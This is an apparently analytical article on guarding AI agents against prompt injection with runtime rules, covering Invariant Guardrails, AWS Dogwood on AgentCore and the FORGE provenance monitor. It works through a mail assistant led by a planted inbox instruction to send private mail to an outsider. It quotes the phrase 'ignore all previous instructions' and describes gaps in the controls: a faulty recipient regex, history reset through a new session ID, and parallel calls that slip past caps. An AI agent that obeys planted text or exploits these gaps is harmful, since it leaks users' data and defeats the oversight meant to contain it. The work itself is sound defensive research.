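| B: planted instruction, email to outsider | stops | stops only if the detector recognises the instruction |
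| E: read, reply to client | **wrongly stops** | allows, unless the detector raises a false alarm |

The second version makes the assistant far more useful, but its protection depends on how well the classifier detects injections. Balunović and colleagues ran a detector from the firm ProtectAI on five rows of customer feedback. It labelled a harmless row containing a token as an injection, with a score of 0.99, and the one row containing an attack as safe, with a score of 0.59. Five rows chosen to illustrate a weakness can't give an error rate, and newer detectors may do better. But the test does show that an ordinary-looking request to include a link can pass as feedback. An attacker with access to the detector can also keep rewording the instruction until it passes.

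Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails* calls classifier-based detection "only a heuristic" and advises combining it with controls on data flow and tool calls. The "formal guarantee" claimed in the 2024 paper still holds for a rule that includes a detector, but it is much weaker, because it only ensures that the agent sends no email after reading an inbox *that the classifier flagged*.

False alarms also have a wider effect than the table shows. `get_inbox` can return many messages at once, and the rule doesn't check the recipient, so one suspicious message stops the assistant from sending any email for as long as the inbox result stays in the context. In the guide's test trace, the user asks the assistant to email a report to the manager, and the rule blocks the email because the inbox also contains an attacker's message. Anyone who can email the user could therefore stop the assistant from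 sending email by writing "ignore all previous instructions".

Adding an outside-recipient condition to the detector rule would fix most of that, but the rule would then block even less. A detector is also most likely to fail against an attacker who has prepared for it, which is the most important case. For a mailbox with sensitive contents, the launch rule therefore seems the better default, with a person confirming outside emails instead of the rule blocking them outright.

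### A recipient pattern that misses attacker.com

The pattern in the launch rule, `.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*`, is meant to match any address outside ourcompany.com, but it tests only the first character after the @. Square brackets in a regular expression match a single character, so `[^ourcompany.com$]` matches any one character except o, u, r, c, m, p, a, n, y, a full stop or a dollar sign.

The pattern doesn't match `eve@attacker.com` because the first character after the @ is "a", which is in the excluded set. The rule therefore doesn't trigger, and the email goes out. The same happens with every lower-case domain that begins with one of the nine listed letters, including outlook.com and yahoo.com.

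The announcement also contains a pattern that handles this case, in another rule: `^(?!.*@ourcompany.com$).*$`. The part in parentheses is a negative lookahead, which rejects text that fits the pattern inside it. So the whole expression matches anything that does not end in `@ourcompany.com`. It still has a gap if the email tool accepts several addresses in one string, because it checks only how the string ends. A stricter rule describes the one acceptable form and fires on everything else:

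```
raise "External email after reading the inbox" if:
    (inbox: ToolOutput) -> (send: ToolCall)
    inbox is tool:get_inbox
    send is tool:send_email
    not match("^[^@,; ]+@ourcompany[.]com$",
              send.function.arguments.to)
```

Working through some addresses by hand gives these results:

| Value of `to` | Launch pattern | Lookahead pattern | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bob@ourcompany.com` | allows | allows | allows |
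| `eve@evil.example` | stops | stops | stops |
| `eve@attacker.com` | **misses** | stops | stops |
| `eve@ourcompany.com.evil.example` | **misses** | stops | stops |
| `eve@attacker.com, bob@ourcompany.com` | **misses** | **misses** | stops |

The stricter rule will also refuse some valid internal addresses, such as one with a display name or capital letters in the domain. Those mistakes are easier to notice than a missed attacker, because users complain about them.

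All this assumes that the engine reads a quoted string as a regular expression. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Security Analyzer*, an early description of the project, defines a plain quoted string as an exact value and only `r"..."` as a pattern. But the first example on the same page shows a quoted pattern matching without the `r`. If plain quoted strings were exact values, the launch rule would never fire on a real address.

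The mistake is easy to miss because a quick test would probably pass. An internal address gets through, as it should, and many outside addresses trigger the rule. The outside addresses in Invariant's documentation, such as `peter@external.com` and `alice@gmail.com`, also begin with letters that make the faulty pattern work. The project description for release 0.3.5 still contained the pattern (Invariant Labs' *Invariant Guardrails*).

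Two rules in the 2024 paper have reversed conditions. One is meant to stop an agent from running certain code after visiting an unsafe website, but its pattern matches trusted.com. The other is meant to allow an email about a private document only to the document's owner, but it fires when the recipient is the owner.

Test traces can catch such errors before deployment. The engine can check a recorded or invented trace without running an agent, so a developer can keep one set of traces that should trigger the rule and another that shouldn't, and rerun both after each change. For the recipient rule, the tests should include an attacker's address that resembles the company's, a list of several recipients, and an address in each field the tool accepts.

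### After the sale to Snyk

The security company Snyk bought Invariant Labs in June 2025 for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). The purchase included Guardrails and Gateway, although the description of release 0.3.5 still names Invariant Labs as the project's owner. The code remains public. MeshKore's *invariant* (2026), a software directory page, dates the repository's last activity to 12 January 2026, which suggests light maintenance at most.

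Snyk's newer tool, Agent Guard, was in private preview when Snyk (2026) launched its agent security products in March. Snyk says it combines fixed rules with trained detectors and can block tool calls made by coding agents. It is unclear whether Agent Guard uses Invariant's engine or rule language.

Neither company appears to have published a detection rate for Guardrails (the share of attacked runs on which a rule fires) or a benign firing rate (the share of legitimate runs on which a rule fires). Balunović and colleagues support their claims with case studies, and Invariant Labs claims low latency but gives no figures. AgentDojo, which Snyk (2025) credits to Invariant's team, was available as a suitable test set.

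## Dogwood: time-limited conditions on an agent's past calls

With Invariant's arrow, one inbox read blocks outside email for as long as the read stays in the model's context. Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released as open source in August 2026, puts a time limit on each condition about the past. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood adds a `when temporal` block for conditions on earlier calls.

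AWS uses Dogwood in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. An agent's tool calls pass through AgentCore's gateway, where a policy engine records them and decides whether to allow each new one. Because the engine keeps its own record, the inbox read stays there even if the harness shortens the conversation.

### Formulas about the past

Dogwood's time operators are shorthand for formulas in a part of *metric first-order temporal logic*, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*. Kekatos and colleagues use the same logic in their replay study, through a monitor called MonPoly.

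An ordinary logical formula, such as "the recipient is outside the firm", is true or false of a single call. A temporal formula is true or false at a position in a trace and can refer to earlier positions. "Metric" means each position has a time, so a formula can limit how far back it refers. "First-order" means a formula can contain variables, which stand for values such as an account number.

Write $\tau_i$ for the time at position $i$, and $i \models \psi$ for "$\psi$ is true at position $i$". The simplest operator is "once", which looks for a single event in a window of length $w$:

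$$i \models \mathrm{once}_{\le w}\,\psi \iff \exists j \le i:\; \tau_i - \tau_j \le w \;\text{ and }\; j \models \psi$$

If the assistant read the inbox at 10:00, "once within an hour, an inbox read" is true at 10:40 and false at 11:20.

"Since" also restricts what happened after that event:

$$i \models \varphi\;\mathrm{since}_{\le w}\,\psi \iff \exists j \le i:\; \tau_i - \tau_j \le w,\;\; j \models \psi,\;\text{ and }\; k \models \varphi \text{ for all } j < k \le i$$

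Let $\psi$ be "a manager approved a transfer" and $\varphi$ be "no transfer finishes at this step". If the manager approves at 10:00 and a transfer finishes at 10:05, the formula is true from 10:00 until 10:05 and then false until the next approval. If no transfer finishes and the window is an hour, the formula stays true until 11:00.

Variables connect a past event to the present call. For a proposed transfer to account $b$, the formula $\mathrm{once}_{\le 1h}\,\mathit{found}(b)$ is true only if a lookup in the last hour returned that same account. Invariant Labs' one-repository rule for GitHub fits the same logic. A call to repository $r$ breaks the rule if there is some other repository $r'$ that the agent has already used:

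$$\exists r':\; r' \neq r \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{once}_{\le w}\,\mathit{used}(r')$$

AgentCore offers four ways to write such conditions.

| Dogwood | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `formerly within 1h P` | "Once": an event matching P occurred in the last hour |
| `Q since within 1h P` | P occurred in the last hour, and Q has held at every step after it |
| `count` | How many matching events the window contains |
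| `sum` | The total of one field, such as an amount, over the matching events |

A `count` or `sum` condition stores its result in a variable, which the rule compares with a threshold. Each match includes its position in the trace, so two transfers of the same amount should count as two. Before Cedar decides, the interpreter evaluates each temporal condition against the recorded events and writes the result into a field of the request, which Cedar reads like any other field.

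### A transfer that needs an earlier lookup

A temporal condition has to name a kind of event as well as a tool. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three.

| Event | When the engine records it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | For each authorized request | The call's arguments |
| `response` | When the tool returns successfully | The arguments and the tool's output |
| `error` | When a policy denies the call or the tool fails | The arguments |

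AWS's main example is a banking agent that may send money only to an account it has looked up. Apart from a shortened gateway name, the order of two fields and an added comment, the rule is:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"FundsTarget___transfer_funds",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway>"
)
when temporal {
    // a recent lookup must have found the destination account
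    formerly within 1h
      AgentCore::Action::"FundsTarget___get_account_balance"::response{
        output.accountId: context.input.toAccount,
        eventResource: resource
      }
};
```

`output.accountId` is the account that the lookup returned, and `context.input.toAccount` is the destination of the proposed transfer. The rule requires them to be equal. It also needs a plain `permit` for the lookup alongside it. Without that, the engine would refuse every lookup and record an error instead of a response, so no transfer could qualify.

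| Calls in the session | Decision on the transfer |
|---|---|
| Transfer with no earlier lookup | Deny |
| Look up an account, then transfer to the same account | Allow |
| Look up one account, then transfer to another | Deny |

This rule is more precise than one that checks only the order of calls, because it also compares values. It stops an agent from paying an account number that it invented or copied from a forged invoice, if the agent never looked the account up.

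However, a lookup doesn't show that the user wanted to pay that account. The lookup tool takes a customer ID, so an attacker who is also a customer could plant an instruction to look up his own record and then pay him. Both calls would comply. To prevent this, the tool would have to return only accounts that the user has approved as payees.

### The inbox rule in Dogwood

AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a rule very like the mail assistant's. A healthcare agent can read patient charts and send notifications to outside systems. Once it has read a chart, the gateway refuses any notification for the rest of the session, though it would allow the same notification if the agent hadn't read a chart in that session. AWS gives the gateway's decisions for this case but no code.

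The rule for the mail assistant could be written as follows. This untested example is based on the documented syntax and does not come from AWS. It assumes plain `permit` rules for `read_inbox`, `fetch_url` and `send_email`, and an email tool that accepts one recipient.

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTarget___send_email",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway>"
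)
when { !(context.input.to like "*@ourfirm.example") }
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
      AgentCore::Action::"MailTarget___read_inbox"::request{
        eventResource: resource
      }
};
```

Both conditions must hold for the `forbid` to apply.

| Run | Outside recipient? | Inbox read in the last 24 hours? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read, reply to colleague | No | Yes | allows |
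| B: planted instruction, email to outsider | Yes | Yes | stops |
| C: email to client, nothing read | Yes | No | allows |
| D: planted instruction, data in web address | Not an email | Yes | **misses** |
| E: read, reply to client | Yes | Yes | **wrongly stops** |

These results match those for the Invariant rule with a correct recipient pattern. A shorter window would let the assistant email clients again sooner, but it would also let an attacker send data out sooner. The inbox text can stay in the model's context long after the window has passed, so a time limit is better for guarding against stale prices or old approvals than for preventing leaks.

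A value comparison helps more with run E. Suppose the assistant also has a tool, `find_client`, that returns addresses from the firm's client database. The `forbid` could have an exception for any recipient that `find_client` returned in the last hour. The reply to the client would go out, and the email to the outsider would still fail unless the attacker's address was in the database. This is the trusted-recipients option with the list kept in the database, so nobody has to edit the policy for each new client. The agent could still send one client's mail to another client.

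Run D needs a separate rule for `fetch_url`. Meta suggests opening only addresses that trusted sources returned. That rule may be awkward to write because AWS's examples compare whole fields, whereas a link in an email is usually inside the body. The mail tool might have to return links as separate fields.

### Requests, responses and parallel calls

When an agent makes several calls at once, whether a rule works depends on the choice between `request` and `response`. In an AWS example relayed by InfoQ, a rule caps transfers at $5,000, and an agent proposes three transfers of $2,000 before any has finished.

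| Proposed transfer | Total of responses | Total of requests, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0, allow | $2,000, allow |
| Second $2,000 | $0, allow | $4,000, allow |
| Third $2,000 | $0, **allow** | $6,000, deny |

A rule that sums responses lets all $6,000 through because no response exists yet, while a rule that sums requests stops the third transfer. The engine includes the current request in the history when it evaluates a condition. It also handles at most one authorization request at a time in each session, according to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). The check on each transfer therefore includes the requests before it, even if the tools are still running.

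Privy, whose software signs cryptocurrency transactions, documents the same gap in its spending caps. It updates the running total only after signing, so parallel requests can all pass. Privy says the caps are meant for "disaster prevention", not strict enforcement.

Counting requests can also block legitimate calls. For example, a cool-down rule forbids a transfer if another took place in the last minute. If the rule counted requests, it would count the current transfer's own request and forbid every transfer, so AWS counts responses instead.

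AWS's rule for single-use approvals also matches responses. It permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the latest approval. AWS says a completed transfer uses up the approval, which is true when the agent makes one call at a time. But as with the cap, two parallel transfers would probably both pass on one approval, because neither has completed when the engine checks the other. An email rule with an exception for approved messages would have the same weakness. The damage would be small if the exception also required the recipient and text to match those approved, since the agent could then only send the same approved email twice.

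The inbox rule has a related problem. AWS notes that the engine records a response shortly after the call completes, and advises waiting for that record before making a call that depends on it. A late record only causes a `permit` rule, such as the lookup rule, to refuse a call it should allow. With a `forbid` rule, such as the inbox rule, a late record would probably let through a call that should be blocked. AWS discusses the delay only for `permit` rules, so this last point is an inference from how the events work.

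Suppose the inbox rule matched `response`, the mail reached the agent at 10:00:00.0, and the engine recorded the response at 10:00:00.3. If the agent proposed an outside email between those times, the history would contain no inbox read, so the rule would not forbid the email. A script that reads the inbox and immediately sends the contents might act within that 0.3-second gap, though a model will often take longer to write its next call.

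The example rule therefore matches `request`, which exists as soon as the engine authorizes the read, before the tool has returned any mail. This causes a few more wrong refusals. A failed read still blocks outside email. If the model proposes an inbox read and an unrelated email in the same response, the rule may refuse the email even though it can't contain anything from the inbox.

AWS's descriptions also differ on whether refused calls count as requests. The authoring guide says the engine records a request event for each "authorized" request. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says denied and failed attempts count towards a limit on requests. If refused calls do count, an attacker could plant an instruction to transfer a huge sum. The engine would refuse the transfer but still count its amount, which would keep the total above the cap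 and block every other transfer until the window passed.

### What the engine's limits mean for a leak rule

The documentation for AgentCore, in AWS's *Temporal policies* and the related guides, sets several limits on these rules.

| Limit | Consequence for stopping leaks |
|---|---|
| 25 temporal policies per engine | Enough for a mail assistant, but tight for an agent with many sources |
| Three temporal operators per policy | A rule can combine only a few past events |
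| Windows of at most 24 hours | An agent that keeps working can outlast the record of what it read |
| History from one session only | A new session has no record of earlier reads |
| Session ID supplied by the caller | Whoever sets the ID can clear the history |
| Matches only on the same gateway | A read through one gateway doesn't restrict a send through another |

The first two limits can quickly matter for a policy based on Meta's Rule of Two. Such a policy would forbid a sink once the agent has used both an untrusted source and a private one. This takes two `formerly` conditions and leaves one operator for an exception, such as a person's approval. A policy can list several sinks, but each condition names a single source tool. With one policy per pair of sources, five untrusted and five private sources use up all 25 policies. The pricing section of AWS's blog post mentions 100 temporal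 policies per engine, which doesn't match the documented quota.

A session expires after 24 hours of inactivity, so a busy session can last longer than 24 hours. An assistant that read the inbox at 9:00 on Monday and kept working could email outsiders after 9:00 on Tuesday, even though the mail was still in its context.

The gateway limit exists because every temporal condition must contain `eventResource: resource`, which restricts the match to the gateway handling the current call. AWS carries the session ID from one gateway to the next, but each gateway evaluates its own policies. A firm that wants the inbox rule to work should therefore put the mailbox and everything that can send data out behind the same gateway. The rule doesn't cover tools that the agent calls directly, such as a local shell. An event history also doesn't track private text after the agent copies it into a file, a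 problem that a system called Tether addresses.

### Who controls the session

The application that calls the gateway chooses the session ID and sends it in a header. This protects reasonably well against planted instructions when the model can only fill in tool arguments. If the agent runs on AgentCore's own runtime, AWS passes the ID between components in a signed token that the agent's code cannot alter. An agent that can run code and send its own requests with the user's credentials may be able to pick a new ID and start with an empty history.

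A dishonest user, like the attacker in the STAC tests, can do the same by starting a new conversation. AWS says its per-session rate limit "is not a security control against a determined caller". AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes separate rate limiting in the gateway, launched alongside Dogwood, but a rate limit doesn't track whether the agent has read the inbox.

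The gateway combines the session ID with the caller's authenticated identity, so two people who use the same ID have separate histories. If the gateway has no authentication, everyone who sends the same ID shares one history. AWS calls temporal policies on gateways without authentication "advisory only".

AWS recommends one session per conversation. This works for a leak rule if each conversation also starts with a fresh context, as in Meta's definition of a session. With one session ID per user, the rule would also catch private text that the agent saved in one conversation and tried to send in the next. But an assistant that read the inbox every morning would almost never be able to email a client, because the last 24 hours would nearly always include an inbox read. A new ID for every request disables the rules, because they have no history to check.

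Changing the rules can also erase the history. When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the open sessions on that engine, and the next request in each of them fails with an error. AWS advises starting a new session and resending the request. If the harness does this automatically but keeps the conversation, the model may still have the inbox in its context while the engine has no record of the read. The engine would then allow Run B's email. AWS doesn't discuss this risk. The harness could avoid it by starting a fresh context along with the new session.

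AWS's blog post and documentation differ on how requests without a session ID are handled. The blog post says that AgentCore generates an ID, which would give the request an empty history and let a `forbid` rule fail silently. The documentation says that the gateway never generates an ID and that such requests fail if the engine contains a temporal policy. The documented behaviour is much safer for a leak rule, and a developer can check for it with a single test call.

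### AWS's own examples contain mistakes

The blog post applies Dogwood to a private bank's trading agent, and several of its rules don't do what the text says, at least in the copy on HKU SPACE's AI Hub:

- One rule should let the agent trade only in a portfolio that a client lookup returned. The code compares the profile ID in the two calls and never reads the portfolio ID.
- A $60,000 cap on trades adds up a cost field from price lookups, not from trades.
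- A rule should withdraw trading rights after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser. The code permits trades *unless* the adviser was in contact during the last 15 minutes, which is the reverse.

A more general problem is that most of the trading rules are separate `permit` rules for the same trade tool. Under Cedar's logic, which Dogwood keeps, one matching `permit` is enough unless a `forbid` applies, whereas the post says a request proceeds if all policies permit it. If all these rules were in one engine, a large, unapproved trade would go through if it had a recent price quote. Requirements that must all hold belong in a single `permit`, or in `forbid` rules with exceptions. AWS's post on natural-language authoring uses the second form, forbidding any refund over $500 unless a supervisor approved that charge in the last 30 minutes.

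The same mistake would disable the inbox rule. If a plain `permit` already allows `send_email`, adding a second `permit` that allows it only when the agent hasn't read the inbox changes nothing. The history condition has to go in a `forbid`, as in the example above.

Developers can't rely on automated analysis to find such errors. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, which AWS gives as its reason for building a separate language instead of extending Cedar. AgentCore can still check that a rule parses and that its tool and field names exist, but the reversed adviser rule could pass both checks. Developers therefore need test traces, as with Invariant's rules. For Dogwood, these should include parallel calls and events just inside and outside each time window.

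### Trying a rule on real traffic

AgentCore also lets a developer test a rule without enforcing it, as AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains. The engine evaluates a log-only policy on every request and records the outcome, but the policy never affects the decision. A developer can set this mode for one policy while the others remain in force, or for the whole engine, so that the gateway enforces no policies.

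The most useful measurement is `LogOnlyDecisionFlips`, the number of requests on which the policy would have changed the decision. For the inbox rule, this is the number of outside emails it would have blocked. If attacks are rare, nearly all of these blocks will be wrong refusals like run E. A firm could learn within a week or so whether the rule would block two emails a day or two hundred.

The number counts requests, not runs, so the firm would have to group the results by session and remove any attacks to get a benign firing rate. The firm would also learn very little about the detection rate from the trial, since ordinary traffic may contain no attacks. A log-only trial of a sequence rule is slightly unrealistic because the email still goes out. Under enforcement, the agent would receive a refusal and might try again or do something else, so the later history would differ.

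### Rules written from plain English

AWS also offers a tool that turns written rules into Dogwood. It splits a document into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express. A language model translates the rest, using a list of the agent's tools and their fields. Dogwood's command-line tools then check each result. If they reject a rule, the model tries again using the error messages, up to a fixed number of rounds.

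AWS gives no accuracy figures for the translations. It says the checks can't confirm that a rule means what its author intended, and that a person should compare each rule with the original sentence. The examples in the post leave out the `eventResource` field that the authoring guide requires in every temporal condition.

Small differences in a rule's wording can change what it blocks. "Block a transfer if the total transferred would exceed $50,000" leaves unclear whether failed attempts count, and in AWS's example the tool counted every request. AWS advises rule writers to specify whether they mean the attempt or the outcome, and adds that rules about order are usually about outcomes. Under that advice, "after reading the inbox, don't email anyone outside" would become a condition on `response`, which a fast script might get past. "After *requesting* the inbox" would be better wording.

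Some rules can't be written in Dogwood. It can refuse an email that contains a Social Security number, but it can't remove the number and send the rest. It has no calendar of weekends or holidays, and it can't add up transfers across a customer's sessions.

### Running Dogwood outside AgentCore

AWS published Dogwood's interpreter under the Apache 2.0 licence, but says it is for exploring and testing the language, not for authorization in production. According to InfoQ, running Dogwood elsewhere requires trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers' histories. For a mail assistant, the recorded responses may include the mail itself, so the log used by the leak rule is another store of private data to protect. Evaluation may also slow as the log grows.

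AWS has since announced a Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, a sandbox for agents that uses Dogwood. AWS also plans to add to the language time windows tied to the calendar, rules for coordinating several agents, and liveness properties, which state that something must eventually happen. Schneider's result suggests that enforcing liveness properties will take more than a gateway that allows or refuses calls.

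## FORGE: rules over what influenced a call

Invariant Guardrails and Dogwood both check a call against a list of earlier events. This works reasonably well for a single agent, because anything it has read could affect what it does next, but less well when several agents share a job. One agent might read the inbox while another, which never sees that mail, emails a client. If both agents' calls go into one list, a rule about order blocks the email because it comes after the inbox read. Separate lists would let the email through, but the monitor could then no longer trace private data that one agent hands to another.

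*Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE (Formal Runtime Guarantee Enforcement), which keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others. The graph's nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results, including approvals and anything one agent sends to another. Edges connect each event to the earlier events it directly depends on. If no path connects two events, FORGE treats them as unrelated, whichever came first. Before a tool call runs, a reference monitor checks the rules against this graph. If the monitor refuses the call, the agent gets an error that can suggest a fix, such as asking for approval.

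### A leak rule that follows chains of influence

FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a logic language in which `X :- Y, Z` means "X holds if Y and Z both hold". The rule against leaks denies an action that sends something to an external recipient, was influenced by untrusted input and may carry sensitive information. Simplified, and with some names changed, it looks like this:

```
Deny(a) :- SendsExternally(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

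Tainted(v) :- Untrusted(v).
Tainted(v) :- DependsOn(v, u), Tainted(u).

HasSecret(v) :- Sensitive(v).
HasSecret(v) :- DependsOn(v, u), HasSecret(u).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted or depends on a tainted event. Because the second `Tainted` rule refers to itself, it can follow a chain of dependencies of any length, through any number of agents. `HasSecret` spreads the same way, so it means only that something sensitive may have influenced the email, not that the email contains a secret.

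### Six events worked by hand

Suppose the mail assistant is now a team of four agents. A coordinator takes the user's request, a mail agent reads the inbox, a reporting agent sends summaries, and a calendar agent confirms meetings. The user asks the team to send a colleague a summary of the inbox and to send a client a note saying that their meeting is at three. An instruction planted in the inbox leads the mail agent to give the reporting agent an outsider's address.

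| Event | What happens | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | The user's request reaches the coordinator | nothing earlier |
| $v_2$ | The inbox text reaches the mail agent | $v_1$ |
| $v_3$ | The mail agent passes a summary and the outsider's address to the reporting agent | $v_1$, $v_2$ |
| $v_4$ | The coordinator gives the calendar agent the client's address and the meeting time | $v_1$ |
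| $v_5$ | The calendar agent proposes an email to the client | $v_4$ |
| $v_6$ | The reporting agent proposes an email to the outsider | $v_3$ |

The rules then give these results:

1. The inbox text, $v_2$, is untrusted and sensitive, so `Tainted` and `HasSecret` both hold for it.
2. The summary, $v_3$, depends on $v_2$, so both also hold for $v_3$.
3. The email to the outsider, $v_6$, depends on $v_3$, so both hold for $v_6$. It goes to an external recipient, so FORGE denies it.
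4. The email to the client, $v_5$, depends only on $v_4$ and, through it, on $v_1$. Neither is tainted, so the leak rule doesn't apply.

The inbox text arrived before the calendar agent proposed its email, but there is no path from one to the other.

| Rule | Email to client ($v_5$) | Email to outsider ($v_6$) |
|---|---|---|
| No outside email after any agent has read the inbox | **wrongly stops** | stops |
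| No outside email after the same agent has read the inbox | allows | **misses** |
| FORGE's leak rule | allows | stops |

This result depends on how the developer divides the work. If the coordinator waited for the mail agent's summary before instructing the calendar agent, $v_4$ would depend on the inbox text and FORGE would refuse both emails.

### Where the edges come from

FORGE can't determine which parts of the input a model used, so it adds an edge between each response and every message in the input. An edge therefore means that one event *may* have influenced another.

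Within a single agent, this makes the leak rule about as imprecise as a rule about order. Once the assistant in run E has read the inbox, the mail is part of the input to every later response, so FORGE blocks the reply the user wanted. The graph should still help if the harness shortens the conversation. If a model call that FORGE records writes the summary, the summary depends on the inbox text and stays tainted after the original text is removed. Invariant Gateway, by contrast, would no longer detect that the assistant had read the inbox.

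FORGE also records a new user message as depending on the last message the user saw. Palumbo and colleagues call this a convention and don't claim that it reflects real influence. Under the simple rule above, taint would pass through the user. If the user read an inbox summary and then dictated an unrelated email, FORGE would treat the email as tainted even if a fresh agent sent it. A rule could stop following the chain at user messages, but it would then miss planted text that the user pasted from the mail.

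Unnecessary edges, which make a leak rule too strict, can make an approval rule too lax. FORGE's airline policy requires the user to confirm a booking before the agent makes it, but it accepts a confirmation anywhere in the history behind the call, even one for a different reservation. FORGE's rule for VS Code Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, has a similar weakness. It blocks `git push`, which publishes code, until a security scan has covered every recent edit. The published rule counts an edit as covered if the scan depends on it and passes, without checking which files were scanned. If the scanner can be pointed at a single folder, an agent could scan the wrong one and still push. These rules also need to compare values, as Dogwood's lookup rule does with account numbers.

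### Checking where the address came from

To allow more legitimate work within one agent, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a second policy that checks a call's arguments. It allows a tainted email if the recipient's address appears in the user's request or on a list the operator maintains. This rule applies to every destination. A separate rule blocks tainted calls that leave the destination blank, because the first rule would have nothing to check.

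Applied to the mail assistant, the two policies would give these results:

| Run | Leak rule | Provenance policy |
|---|---|---|
| B: planted instruction, email to outsider | stops | stops |
| D: planted instruction, data in web address | stops if web requests count as sends | stops |
| E: client's address is in the user's request | **wrongly stops** | allows |
| E: client's address appears only in the inbox | **wrongly stops** | **wrongly stops** |

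Run D fails under the provenance policy because the agent made up the web address. The policy allows such an address only if the user asked for browsing and the address carries no data from the agent's context.

The extra precision comes from comparing values, since the graph is unchanged. FORGE still checks only whether the same address appears somewhere trustworthy, not why the model chose it. The destination rule also doesn't check the text of the email, so a planted instruction might still get private information sent to a client the user named.

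For actions such as deletion, other rules in the policy require the user to have asked for that kind of action and, in most cases, for that particular target. If the user says "delete the largest file", FORGE works out which file is largest from the tool's listing and compares it with the model's choice. This check alone would be unsafe, because after the first deletion a new listing would show the next file as the largest. FORGE therefore refuses the call if any listing in the context points to a different file.

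### What the guarantee assumes

FORGE guarantees that no action that breaks the policy will run, provided it sees every action and the graph and other facts are accurate. It records events through code added to several agent frameworks and two Python libraries for web requests, so code that opens its own network connection bypasses it. FORGE can also miss events if an instrumented function starts parallel tasks that send their own messages.

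FORGE handles one timing problem that affects AgentCore. Each authorization request includes a number that specifies how much of the graph the policy engine must have, and the engine waits until its copy has caught up. A fast script therefore shouldn't be able to send an email before the inbox read appears in the engine's copy.

Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so a rule limited to the last hour needs explicit bookkeeping with timestamps. Its facts are also either true or false, so FORGE has to convert a classifier's 70% probability into one or the other. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also builds a Datalog graph from an agent's trace, but attaches probabilities to the starting facts and carries them through the graph.

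### Security and lost work

In the simplest experiment, a GPT-4.1-mini agent had access to files at four security levels. One file contained a planted instruction to send secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". With only a written policy in its prompt, the agent leaked the plans in all five trials. FORGE's leak rule blocked all six attempts to email them out, and the agent still completed every trial of a legitimate task. That task was an email to an internal recipient, so the experiment had no equivalent of run E. A rule based on order would probably have done just as well with this single agent. Mean runtime rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds.

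Palumbo and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a harder test, and ran its 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases five times with GPT-4o. They compared FORGE's provenance policy with a tool filter, in which a model decides from the user's request which tools the agent may use. They also used FORGE to enforce the policy from FIDES, a system that labels data by trust and secrecy. In every row below, the agent received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

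| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.40 s |
| FORGE, FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% | 7.70 s |

These attack figures exclude cases in which FORGE blocked every call the attacker wanted. AgentDojo's scoring counts some of those attempts as successes, which gives 0.6% for the FIDES policy and 0.9% for the provenance policy. The attacks that still worked got the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, which the monitor didn't check. FORGE can treat a message as an action that needs permission, so a deployment could also check final answers.

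Checking individual arguments let the agent finish far more tasks than judging the whole context did, but it still disrupted many of them. The provenance policy refused at least one call in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs, a benign firing rate of 31%, compared with 59% for the FIDES policy. The agent completed the task in only 36 of those 151 runs. Compared with the tool filter, the provenance policy stopped about three more attacks in every hundred and lost about eleven more ordinary tasks. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for an assistant with access to a mailbox full of medical records, but probably not for one that books restaurants.

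The results may also overstate how well the policy works. Several of its rules are so specific that they look fitted to AgentDojo's tasks, and the test used one of the benchmark's standard attacks, which was not adapted to get around FORGE.

### Rules across several agents

The test of a rule that spans agents uses MALADE, a system of five agents that studies drug side effects. An agent must get approval before it queries the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels, and the approval doesn't carry over to its next session. The rule enforces this by following the graph only within the current session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, no unapproved query went through. The agents reached the correct answer in every trial, with or without FORGE. Mean runtime rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, and the cost per trial rose from $0.059 to $0.071. The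 trials tested a procedure, since the labels are public and the error message included an instruction to keep asking for approval until it was granted.

A demonstration with OpenClaw, a personal assistant, is closer to a data leak. Palumbo and colleagues split the assistant into four agents with separate memories. A manager's agent asks the user's personal agent when the user is free, and the first draft of the answer mentions doctor's appointments and a family dinner. FORGE blocks that draft, and the second gives only the times. The rule behind this block relies on a language model to recognise personal reasons, so it could miss a cleverly worded one. A stricter rule blocks unreleased project data from reaching a client unless the graph behind the response contains a vice-president's approval. The paper gives no error rates for these scenarios.

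### Customer service and the earlier versions

Another experiment used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times. The prompt included the written policy both with and without FORGE. FORGE raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. With FORGE, airline tasks took about 5% longer and retail tasks took about the same time.

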